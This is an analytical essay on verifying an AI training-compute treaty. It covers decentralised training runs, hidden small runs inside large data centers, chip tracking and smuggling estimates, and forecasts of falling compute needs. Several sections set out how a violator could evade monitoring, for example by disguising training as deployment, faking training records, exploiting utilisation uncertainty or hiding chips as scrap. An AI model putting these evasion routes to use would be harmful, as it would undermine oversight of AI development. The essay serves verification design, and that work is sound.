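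The run was less efficient than its low communication time suggests. By the six-operations rule, each chip did about 5 × 10^14 operations per second during the training periods. If a B200 is about as fast as a GB200, that is a fifth of its rated 16-bit speed, and half the utilisation assumed for the power estimates above. Fitting a large model onto eight chips may have slowed the run more than the internet connection did.

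Larger claims have followed, with less evidence. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, a column for followers of the blockchain that Covenant-72B used, reports that the developers of a 100-billion-parameter model called Orion reached over 65% of data-center efficiency in an early run. Another issue of the column mentions a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four nodes. A demonstration can show that a model of that size fits on the network without training it for long. The network's better-documented later model is smaller, at 10 billion parameters. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in the summer of 2026 in which participants took turns improving it.

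Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, which was more than half a year old by then. Even so, it used 50 times the compute that triggers monitoring under the strictest draft treaty, and about half the compute at which that treaty's ban begins. Each participant's eight B200s were equivalent to about 20 H100s, just over the 16-chip limit, so each would have had to declare its site. INTELLECT-1 used six times the compute that triggers monitoring, but its sites had eight H100s each, so none would have had to be declared for its size alone.

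### How worried verifiers should be

Epoch AI calculates that the compute of decentralised runs grew about 20 times a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 5 times for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. But Epoch AI doubts that small projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, whose computers at their peak could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could do 3 × 10^27.

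The 2026 runs with published figures support the doubts. Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that compute.

Frontier companies have little reason to train over the internet, because they can afford better data centers. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single campuses and to link several mainly when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. If that is right, verifiers can keep monitoring the largest developers by watching large sites for years.

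Scher and Thiergart agree that large runs will probably stay in a few big data centers if nothing restricts them. But they argue that an agreement banning such runs would give a violator a reason to accept the inconvenience of spreading one out, perhaps across several sites of around 5,000 chips each. A state also doesn't have to recruit volunteers, as it can assign chips it already controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) requires verifiers to rule out both hidden data centers and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". This seems a better guide for treaty design than the sceptical forecasts, which are mostly about companies with nothing to hide.

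Network links could still expose a distributed run. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that even if each facility were small enough to escape notice, connecting them would take a lot of fibre, and construction crews would be easy to track. This argument is convincing for the 10-gigawatt design but much weaker for runs like Google's 12-billion-parameter test, which needed no new cables.

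Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, needs fewer exchanges between chips. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. Most of the nodes only had to run the model and send back its attempts. Distributed methods may therefore undermine a treaty's limits on post-training before its other limits.

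At declared sites, inspectors could restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of, for instance, 128 chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but can't join a larger training run. Text takes up very little bandwidth, so the limit could be strict. It would have to be far stricter than one designed for ordinary training, because Decoupled DiLoCo needs less than 1% of the usual traffic.

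Spreading a run over several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and usually increases it because the training is less efficient. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s. Housing them in sites of less than 10 megawatts would take at least 38 buildings, each with its own power supply and technicians, and buying the chips would cost about $9 billion. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs so few chips that a single site is already hard to recognise, so a violator gains little by splitting it. Distributed training helps a violator most with runs between these sizes, where one site would be visible but several smaller ones might not be.

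## Small training runs inside large declared sites

A state with a large declared site can train a forbidden model on a small part of it, without having to hide a building or spread the run over several. Satellites can't show what the chips inside are doing, so verifiers would need access to the site.

### One part in five thousand

Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, held about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026. One percent of that capacity (14,750 H100-equivalents), running at 40% utilisation, performs 5.9 × 10^18 operations per second. It could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days while leaving 99% of the site free for ordinary work. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need the whole site for the same time and displace nearly everything else the owner does there, which customers might notice.

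Over 100 days, the whole site can perform about 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the strictest draft treaty, would use 0.02% of that. To rule out such a run by accounting for the chips' time, verifiers would have to explain 99.98% of that time.

A small run's share of a site shrinks as the site grows. If the building due to open at Colossus 2 in February 2027 has similar chips, the same 14,750 H100-equivalents will be about 0.8% of the site. The compute of the largest known site has recently grown about 3.3 times a year. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell threefold a year, the share of the largest site needed to reach that capability would fall about tenfold each year. A run that needs 20% of the largest site's 100-day capacity today would need 0.02% three years later. Neither rate is sure to last. Frontier-scale runs grow along with the sites, so they should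 remain much easier to notice.

### What power and network traffic reveal

Verifiers could estimate how much work a site's chips did and subtract the work that the operator declared. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The simplest counts the hours that chips were active, then works out how many of them the declared jobs explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × best achievable utilisation)

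The weak point is utilisation, which ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, hardware and software. If verifiers assume that an operator can achieve at most 40%, but it actually achieves 41%, the difference at Colossus 2 would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than a hundred times the strictest limit. Verifiers could assume a higher figure to be safe, but then honest operators with less efficient software couldn't explain all their hours.

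Power meters provide a second estimate, but converting electricity to operations is also imprecise because the ratio depends on the number format, how much data the chips move to and from memory, and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, the run's speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A swing of that size across Colossus 2 would be at least as large as the output of the 14,750 H100-equivalents in the example. Chips also repeat some operations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Verifiers would have to judge whether the excess had an innocent explanation.

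A site-wide total is therefore useful only for detecting large violations. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to work best in the early years of an agreement, when a small fraction of undeclared compute is still tolerable.

The size of the campus has less effect on measurements of individual machines. In one scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors get temporary access to an operator's code and record the power use and network traffic of an approved job. They later look only for departures from that pattern. Scher and Thiergart think that without such a baseline, an operator could disguise training as ordinary use by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%, which a state could tolerate.

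Verifiers could also install network taps, which copy the data passing between servers and could reveal the exchanges that training requires, even in a small run. But a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples. Baker and colleagues say that using such data to show that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem. Tapping the connections between individual chips would require redesigned hardware. Taps further out would miss much of a small run's traffic, because a run of 10^24 FLOP over 100 days needs only about 116 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which fit in two racks.

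### Keeping groups of chips apart

Verifiers may not need to interpret the traffic if they can limit it, as Scher and Thiergart propose for groups of 128 chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would similarly remove the fast network between racks and restrict the slower one that carries users' requests.

A limit of 10 megabytes per second per rack would probably be enough for text. At that speed, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter. Low-communication methods would make the limit much less effective. Covenant-72B, the 2026 model trained over the internet, used updates that were compressed about 146-fold and exchanged every 30 steps. With the same compression and ten seconds per step, a trillion-parameter run would spend roughly 45 minutes communicating for every five minutes of calculation, making training about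 ten times slower. This is a rough extrapolation from a much smaller model and far fewer participants.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of the compute that China could secretly divert starts at 0.1% of the world's total. If hidden chips made up that share, a tenfold slowdown would be far too small, because monitored chips would have to train about a thousand times slower to offer a violator no more than the hidden ones.

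Plan A would also wipe each rack's memory regularly, so that a model trained slowly in one place couldn't accumulate improvements. In an early test by Amodo Design, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Removing the storage drives from the racks might make wiping much faster.

Bandwidth limits, unusually, work equally well on a campus of any size, because their effect depends on whether the forbidden run fits inside one group of chips. A group of 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP by itself, but only 226 days to reach 10^24 and 23 days to reach 10^23, the strictest draft's limit for post-training. A rack of 72 GB200s would reach 10^24 in 161 days and 10^23 in 16 days. Bandwidth limits could therefore be a strong barrier under a lenient treaty that bans only large runs, but a weak one under a strict treaty that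 also bans small runs.

### Checking the operator's records

Most current proposals for checking how chips are used build on *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. Its approach combines a register of chips, logs of their activity, and training records that a verifier can test by repeating part of the training. The idea of repeating training segments comes from 2021 research on "proof of learning".

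The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data, settings and random numbers used. A verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later copy. For a deployed model, the verifier can instead rerun a random sample of users' requests. These reruns have to happen on computers that both sides trust, so that the verifier can rely on the result and the operator doesn't lose trade secrets.

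If an operator declares a small permitted model but trains something else, a verifier who repeats the declared job should get results that don't match the operator's. However, repeating every declared job would not reveal one that the operator left out. Finding an omitted job requires either a reliable total of the computation the chips performed or samples taken from the chips.

Samples could come from security features inside the chips or from separate monitors. Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof box. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments, and verifiers would compare them with the job the operator declared for that chip at that time. A snapshot that matches no declared job would be evidence of undeclared work, even if that work used only a tiny part of the campus.

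Repeating an honestly reported computation doesn't reproduce the result exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments these differences were small relative to signs of cheating, and that operators can control them with little overhead when running a finished model. Faked records are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen checks against them, but say it is unclear which would be sufficient.

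### How many samples are enough

Suppose a share *p* of a site's chip-hours goes to forbidden work, and verifiers check *n* chips at independent, random moments. If a check always recognises forbidden work, the chance of catching it at least once is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to Colossus 2, assuming that the site is fully used for 100 days at 40% utilisation.

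| Size of forbidden run | Share of the site's work | Chance of detection with 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.002% | 0.2% | 150,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.02% | 2% | 15,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.2% | 18% | 1,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2% | 87% | 150 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 20% | Nearly 100% | 14 |

For small shares, the number of samples needed is about three divided by the share. Even tens of thousands of samples would be a trivial part of the site's work. If each check took one chip-hour, 15,000 checks would take the whole campus 37 seconds. A trusted cluster of 100 H100s could run the same checks in about six days, or in two months if the work took ten times as long on the verifier's equipment.

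False alarms are more of a problem. If a check wrongly flags one innocent sample in 1,000, 15,000 samples will produce about 15 false alarms along with three real detections. For the 10^27 run, 14 samples would be unlikely to produce even one false alarm. The smaller the share of the site a run uses, the lower the false alarm rate therefore has to be. Repeating the check wouldn't clear unusual but legitimate software, which would probably fail every time.

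If a check detects only half of the forbidden work it encounters, verifiers need about twice as many samples. The samples must also be independent. Chips in the same rack often work on the same job, so a hundred snapshots from one rack may reveal little more than one.

### When training looks like deployment

Reinforcement learning blurs the difference between training and deployment, which many of these methods depend on. Some chips run the model to generate large numbers of attempts at practice tasks, and other chips then use the scored attempts to adjust its parameters. Generating the attempts is the same calculation as answering customers, so a verifier who watched only the first group of chips would see what looks like deployment.

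This reduces the part of the run that looks like training. If, for illustration, generating attempts takes 90% of the compute, a run of 10^24 FLOP contains 10^23 FLOP of recognisable training. A verifier who can recognise only that part would need about 150,000 samples at Colossus 2 instead of 15,000.

Bandwidth limits are also less effective, because the chips that generate attempts mostly send text. These chips also need to receive new parameters from time to time, so verifiers would need to limit the data going into a group as well as the data coming out. Limiting incoming data is harder if customers legitimately send images or video.

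Reinforcement learning also weakens one of the better safeguards against faked training records. Verifiers can require an operator to process the training data in a random order, which makes it much harder to fake a history by carefully arranging the data. Baker and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the model generates its data during training. Verifiers might instead check how the operator produced the data, but that adds another test, which could have its own errors.

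A more promising idea is to test whether a chip's output could have come from an approved model that doesn't change. In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed that every output should be reproducible from such a model with small amounts of input and compute. An ordinary answer would pass, while a large training run would exceed both limits by a factor of about a million. The test would catch the step that adjusts the parameters. It wouldn't catch attempts generated by an approved model, so verifiers would still have to know whether chips elsewhere were being used to train on them. It is also unclear whether the limits can exclude training without restricting legitimate services.

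### What could be ready, and when

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated each method's feasibility and the years it would need. The table compares those ratings with what happens as the forbidden run takes up less of the site.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | Effect of a smaller run | Feasibility and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of declared jobs | Nothing alone, but gives verifiers claims to check | A missing job is harder to notice | High, under 1 year |
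| Bandwidth limits | Runs that span several groups of chips | Fail if the run fits in one group | High, under 1 year |
| Power and traffic baselines | Departures from an approved job | Site totals fail first; readings of single machines hold up better | High, under 2 years |
| Repeat runs | False descriptions of declared jobs | More samples needed | Medium, 1 to 5 years |
| Secure monitors beside chips | Undeclared work on a chip | Little effect if they cover every chip | Medium, 2 to 5 years |

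Small runs can evade most of the methods that could be ready soonest. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can partly make up for immature technology. Inspectors could read the code that a site runs, which needs little new research. But that code might be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and inspectors would need to be sure that the site was actually running the code they read.

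Baker and colleagues are also cautious about the technical methods, and expect that violators could circumvent them until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Security features in existing chips are a particular concern. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but a small run needs few people. OpenAI lists 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a violator with a few hundred chips could manage with far fewer.

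The six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose might not cover the strictest treaty, even if all of them worked. Their report deals with activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP on 290 H100s is well below that scale.

Plan A is more recent, but important parts are also unfinished. It relies on repeating some of the work on computers that the verifier trusts, which could expose customers' conversations and the operator's methods. Reproducing an output also doesn't show whether the program that produced it was training a model. The verifier needs either a reliable way to judge the code or a list of approved programs and models, and the list would have to be updated for legitimate changes.

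### Monitoring each chip

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verifiers can still monitor declared sites as the compute threshold falls. If verifiers monitor every chip individually, they can check whether each one is doing permitted work, however many other chips are nearby. They don't have to find a small run in a large campus's total activity.

This is a good reply for bandwidth limits and secure monitors, which apply to each group or chip, but it doesn't help with methods that measure a whole building or check only a few samples. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only specialised AI chips, and they leave open whether external devices can verify every chip that lacks its own security features.

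Complete coverage would be expensive. If all of Colossus 2's capacity came from GB200s, the site would have about 590,000 chips, and verifiers would need a monitor for each. Monitoring whole racks instead would take only about 8,200 monitors, but the readings would be less precise. Building security into the chips could mean replacing those already installed. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A lower threshold also brings more owners under monitoring, including many with far less money than SpaceXAI.

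As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut power to a site that verifiers can't clear. Shutting down a gigawatt campus over a suspected run on 0.02% of it would be hard to justify to its owner and customers. Switching off only the racks that verifiers can't check would cost much less, but the monitoring would have to be detailed enough to identify them.

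## Counting chips instead of finding buildings

Inspectors can only monitor a chip if they know where it is, and no search from outside will reliably find a container of 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could largely avoid that search by following every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If the tracking works, a violator can't get the chips to fill a secret building.

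### Where inspectors could count

Inspectors could count AI chips or their parts at each step from manufacture to the data center. A chip begins as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. A packaging plant mounts one or more dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data, and connects them all with thousands of tiny wires. The finished chip then goes to a testing facility, a server manufacturer, and finally a data center.

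Few companies can do the early steps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make leading-edge HBM, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A newcomer would struggle to catch up, because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a packaging mistake wastes all the expensive parts in the package.

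Inspectors can also check the counts against one another. Nvidia's Blackwell chip contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so for a plant that makes only Blackwells:

chips made ≤ memory stacks received ÷ 8

A plant that receives 8 million stacks and reports 900,000 chips, at eight stacks per chip, has to account for the other 800,000 stacks. Much of the difference may be real waste, so a dishonest plant could hide some working chips by reporting them as scrap. If a plant that makes a million Blackwells a year hid 0.1% of them this way, it would have 1,000 unrecorded chips, enough for about eight training runs of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. It would have to hide more than a tenth of its output to supply a single run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time.

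Besides counting chips, Koopmanschap and Barten would have states halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track, and normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment outside the monitored system. Of the eight proposals they compared, seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

### Twenty million of what?

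Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not. Their figures come from Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Owners*.

These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the capacity of 23 million H100s, or about four each. Verifiers searching for a million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be looking for only 250,000 chips.

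The 20.2 million figure is for the end of 2025 and is already well out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Nvidia's expected 2026 shipments alone would push the total above 40 million.

"Traced" also overstates the method, because Epoch AI doesn't follow individual chips. For Nvidia, it estimates total sales and divides them among the big customers by their share of revenue. It gets those shares from Nvidia's statements to investors, analysts' estimates and the customers' spending. Some owners provide better evidence. For example, the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in a share prospectus that it had 250,000 AI chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024.

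Estimates of this kind can change a lot. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data describes an April correction that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, because analysts had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data records that a month earlier they cut their estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using figures from Amazon.

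### Why an unknown owner doesn't mean a hidden site

Most of the chips without a named owner probably belong to ordinary businesses. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, and analysts concentrate on them. The rest of the market includes dozens of smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, and government-backed projects to build national AI capacity. Nvidia made 15% of its 2025 data center revenue from such projects and named Canada, France and the Netherlands among the main locations. Epoch AI's charts even put Tesla under "other", though Tesla told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

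Many chips are also between owners or waiting for a building. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. The remaining 4 million or so would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, more than all the chips listed under "other". Verifiers couldn't treat every chip outside a working data center as suspicious, and a violator could exploit this by keeping chips "in transit" for months.

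An unknown owner is one that outside analysts can't name from public sources. The manufacturer or a server company may well have the name in its sales records, and an agreement could give verifiers the right to see those records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster would be that large only if one violator had collected all the untraced chips.

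Knowing who owns chips also doesn't establish who uses them. Epoch AI's database records the owners of chips, but not where the chips are or who rents them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, nearly all of which belonged to other companies. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Outsiders know that Google owns these chips, but the gap between the low and high estimates of DeepMind's use is larger than the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

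### How many chips leaked past export controls

American export controls are the best available evidence of how well chip tracking works without a treaty. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It uses two methods, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

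For the first method, the analysts added up the chips in cases from indictments and news investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips may not be in China.

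The analysts then adjusted for doubtful allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The last term, the share of smuggling that reporters and authorities detected, is largely a guess. They assumed it was about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80% (a footnote gives 10 to 60%). If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million in total, and a rate of 80% would imply fewer than 190,000. The method's central estimate is 530,000.

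The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, the analysts assumed 38 to 150 dealers and between about 200 and 12,000 chips per dealer. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either method's own, partly because the analysts averaged the two sets of simulated results. The narrowing would be reasonable if the methods' errors were unrelated, but the evidence for both includes some of the same smuggled chips. An earlier estimate of 452,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk offers limited confirmation, because it built on a CNAS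 study whose method Epoch AI also borrowed.

Customs records support the idea that the flow was large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that entered it (Fortune, 2025). C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records along with trade data and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

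Verifiers could compare customs records without inspectors on the ground, but this would detect only large flows. The 290 H100s needed for a 10^24 FLOP run in 100 days cost about $9 million. That is 0.3% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures, small enough to be hidden by ordinary differences in how two countries record the same trade.

A treaty might reduce the losses considerably. China doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that American rules ban, but a treaty member would have to stop such sales and let inspectors count the chips at their destination. Nvidia inspects some customers, and one broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from its staff. But smaller orders may not require one, and a government that wanted a few hundred chips could be more careful than a dealer who has to advertise for buyers. Despite these losses, only two of the eight proposals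 that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include measures to detect illegal chip trade.

### When one percent goes missing

If verifiers could account for 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 200,000 would still be missing. The table shows how many 100-day runs those chips could complete at 40% utilisation, and how many Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would allow.

| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of world stock | Runs with 1% missing | Runs with 660,000 smuggled |
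|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.0014% | 700 | 2,300 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 0.014% | 70 | 230 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 0.14% | 7 | 23 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 1.4% | None | 2 |

An account that is 99% complete would therefore be nearly good enough for the most permissive treaties and almost useless for the strictest. Even for a 10^27 FLOP run, it leaves some risk, because a violator with all 200,000 missing chips could finish in about 143 days. But one violator is unlikely to have them all, since the chips would probably be scattered among thieves and careless owners, with others missing only because of clerical errors. Collecting 290,000 chips would be a huge operation, while 290 could come from a single diverted delivery.

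Missing 1% of chips also becomes a bigger problem as the world's stock grows. If the total passes 40 million H100-equivalents, 1% will be more than 400,000, enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 100 days. Verifiers would have to improve their accuracy every year to keep the number of missing chips constant.

A treaty's chip accounts could be much more accurate than Epoch AI's. Estimates based on revenue will always be off by several percent, but a register that lists every chip by serial number can show that a single one is missing. Its weakness would be false entries, such as a chip that the owner keeps but reports as scrapped, or a sale to a company that exists only on paper. The front company in the Supermicro case was a named buyer, so a register that recorded only buyers would have listed its chips as accounted for.

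To catch false entries, inspectors could pick chips from the register at random and check that each is where it should be. As with random checks on what chips are doing, the smaller the missing share, the more checks inspectors would need. If 290,000 of 20.2 million chips were missing, about 210 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 290 were missing, the same chance would take about 210,000 checks. Checking a whole rack in one visit would help less than checking the same number of chips picked individually, because chips in the same rack may well disappear together.

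### New chips and old ones

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that as the compute threshold falls, tracking new chips loses less of its effectiveness than searching for hidden sites does. A chip leaving a packaging plant is equally easy to count whether the forbidden run needs 100,000 chips or 100. They concede that a violator who needs fewer chips can more easily steal enough of them in transit, but they see no particular run size at which tracking stops working.

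The claim seems right as a comparison. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume, without testing, that their tracking system would be technically sufficient. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and the problem of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A lower threshold doesn't make an individual chip harder to count, but it reduces the number of missing chips verifiers can tolerate. The system would fail gradually, with no obvious point at which states would know it had stopped protecting them.

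Tracking chips from the factory does not cover those that already exist. When an agreement began, verifiers would have to trace all the unregistered chips, including smuggled ones, and at recent growth rates a year's delay would roughly double that stock. The oldest chips also have the poorest records. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia only from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers from 2024. The missing years hardly affect the total because, as Epoch AI points out, recent sales make up most of the world's capacity, but they matter more to a verifier looking for a few hundred chips.

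Old chips also don't become harmless quickly. In its estimate for CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes the company will retire no chips in 2026 because demand for older ones is still strong. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the chips of 2025 will be only about 1% of it by 2030. But they will still do as many operations per second, and better algorithms will let each operation achieve more. A state with a few thousand hidden chips could also use some of them as spares. It is uncertain how long it could keep a small cluster running this way, but verifiers couldn't count on old chips wearing out before better algorithms made them sufficient for a dangerous run.

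A count would miss some chips unless the agreement defined AI chips broadly. Epoch AI's total covers five designers. It leaves out the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Meta has designed and installed for itself, and chips from Chinese companies such as Cambricon and Biren. A treaty could add these fairly easily, since they are also specialised products with few buyers.

Consumer graphics cards would be much harder to include in a chip count, because shops sell them to individuals all over the world. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis but warn that training methods that need less communication could make the cards useful to a violator. If a card did a tenth of the work of an H100, 2,900 cards could complete a 10^24 run in 100 days, ignoring their smaller memory and slower connections. A single order for that many would be conspicuous, but a hundred smaller orders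 would not. Of the eight proposals, only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on chips not made for AI.

Production outside the agreement would also make the count less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects those to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, or about 1 million H100-equivalents that year. That would hardly affect the balance between the two countries' AI industries, but it would be enough for more than 3,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP. A strict agreement would therefore need inspectors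 in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and they would have to track memory as carefully as finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory can't make frontier chips today, but they expect secret production to become feasible as the threshold falls and simpler chips suffice, although such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

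## What models and scenarios imply for the mid-2030s

A better training method helps both a violator with a few hundred chips and a company with a million. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how these two effects combine. The model shows how the largest campuses can keep growing while dangerous training runs shrink, but it contains no growth rates, so anyone using it to make forecasts for the mid-2030s has to add them.

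### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leaders

Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency in money. A developer's budget buys a certain number of operations, and those operations produce a model of a certain quality:

performance = A(H(budget))

H converts dollars to FLOP and depends on the price and speed of chips. A converts FLOP to performance and depends on the training method. Both improve over time.

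The *access effect* is the fall in the budget needed for a fixed level of performance. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. The *performance effect* is the improvement in what a fixed budget can achieve. Everyone benefits from it, but the developer with the largest budget still gets the best model, so it will usually be the first to reach a new capability.

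In one scenario, a company that spends heavily to lead the field reaches a dangerous capability first. Efficiency gains then bring that capability within reach of a smaller company and eventually an individual, but by then the leader can train far more capable models.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers get efficiency gains at the same time, and that nobody can use an AI model they didn't train. They then relax all three assumptions. Spending on training rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest developers, who also increasingly keep new methods to themselves. Both changes widen the leaders' advantage, but the publication or theft of a model can erase it.

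The leaders' advantage also shrinks if better models stop being more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. Once the leaders reach that point, better methods help them little, while everyone else continues to catch up.

An agreement that limits capability would deliberately create a ceiling. Developers who comply would stop there, but a violator's costs would keep falling as long as training methods improved. Applied to a treaty, the model therefore implies that lawful developers' lead over a secret project shrinks the longer the limit stays in place.

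### How soon a run would fit in a small building

Suppose a training run needs P0 megawatts when someone first reaches a capability, and verifiers can find sites down to Pd megawatts. If better methods divide the compute needed by *a* each year, and better chips multiply the work done per watt by *h*, then:

years until the run fits under the limit = ln(P0 ÷ Pd) ÷ ln(*a* × *h*)

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4, needs 188 megawatts on H100s for 100 days. If the detection limit is 10 megawatts, roughly where satellite searches start to fail, and *a* = 3 and *h* = 1, the run's power demand falls to the limit after ln(18.8) ÷ ln(3), or 2.7 years. A run of 10^28 FLOP starts at about 3,760 megawatts and takes about twice as long to reach the limit.

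| Yearly gains | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, to 10 MW | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, to 0.1 MW | 10^28 FLOP, to 10 MW | 10^28 FLOP, to 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1.5, *h* = 1 | 7.2 years | 18.6 years | 14.6 years | 26 years |
| *a* = 3, *h* = 1 | 2.7 years | 6.9 years | 5.4 years | 9.6 years |
| *a* = 3, *h* = 1.34 | 2.1 years | 5.4 years | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
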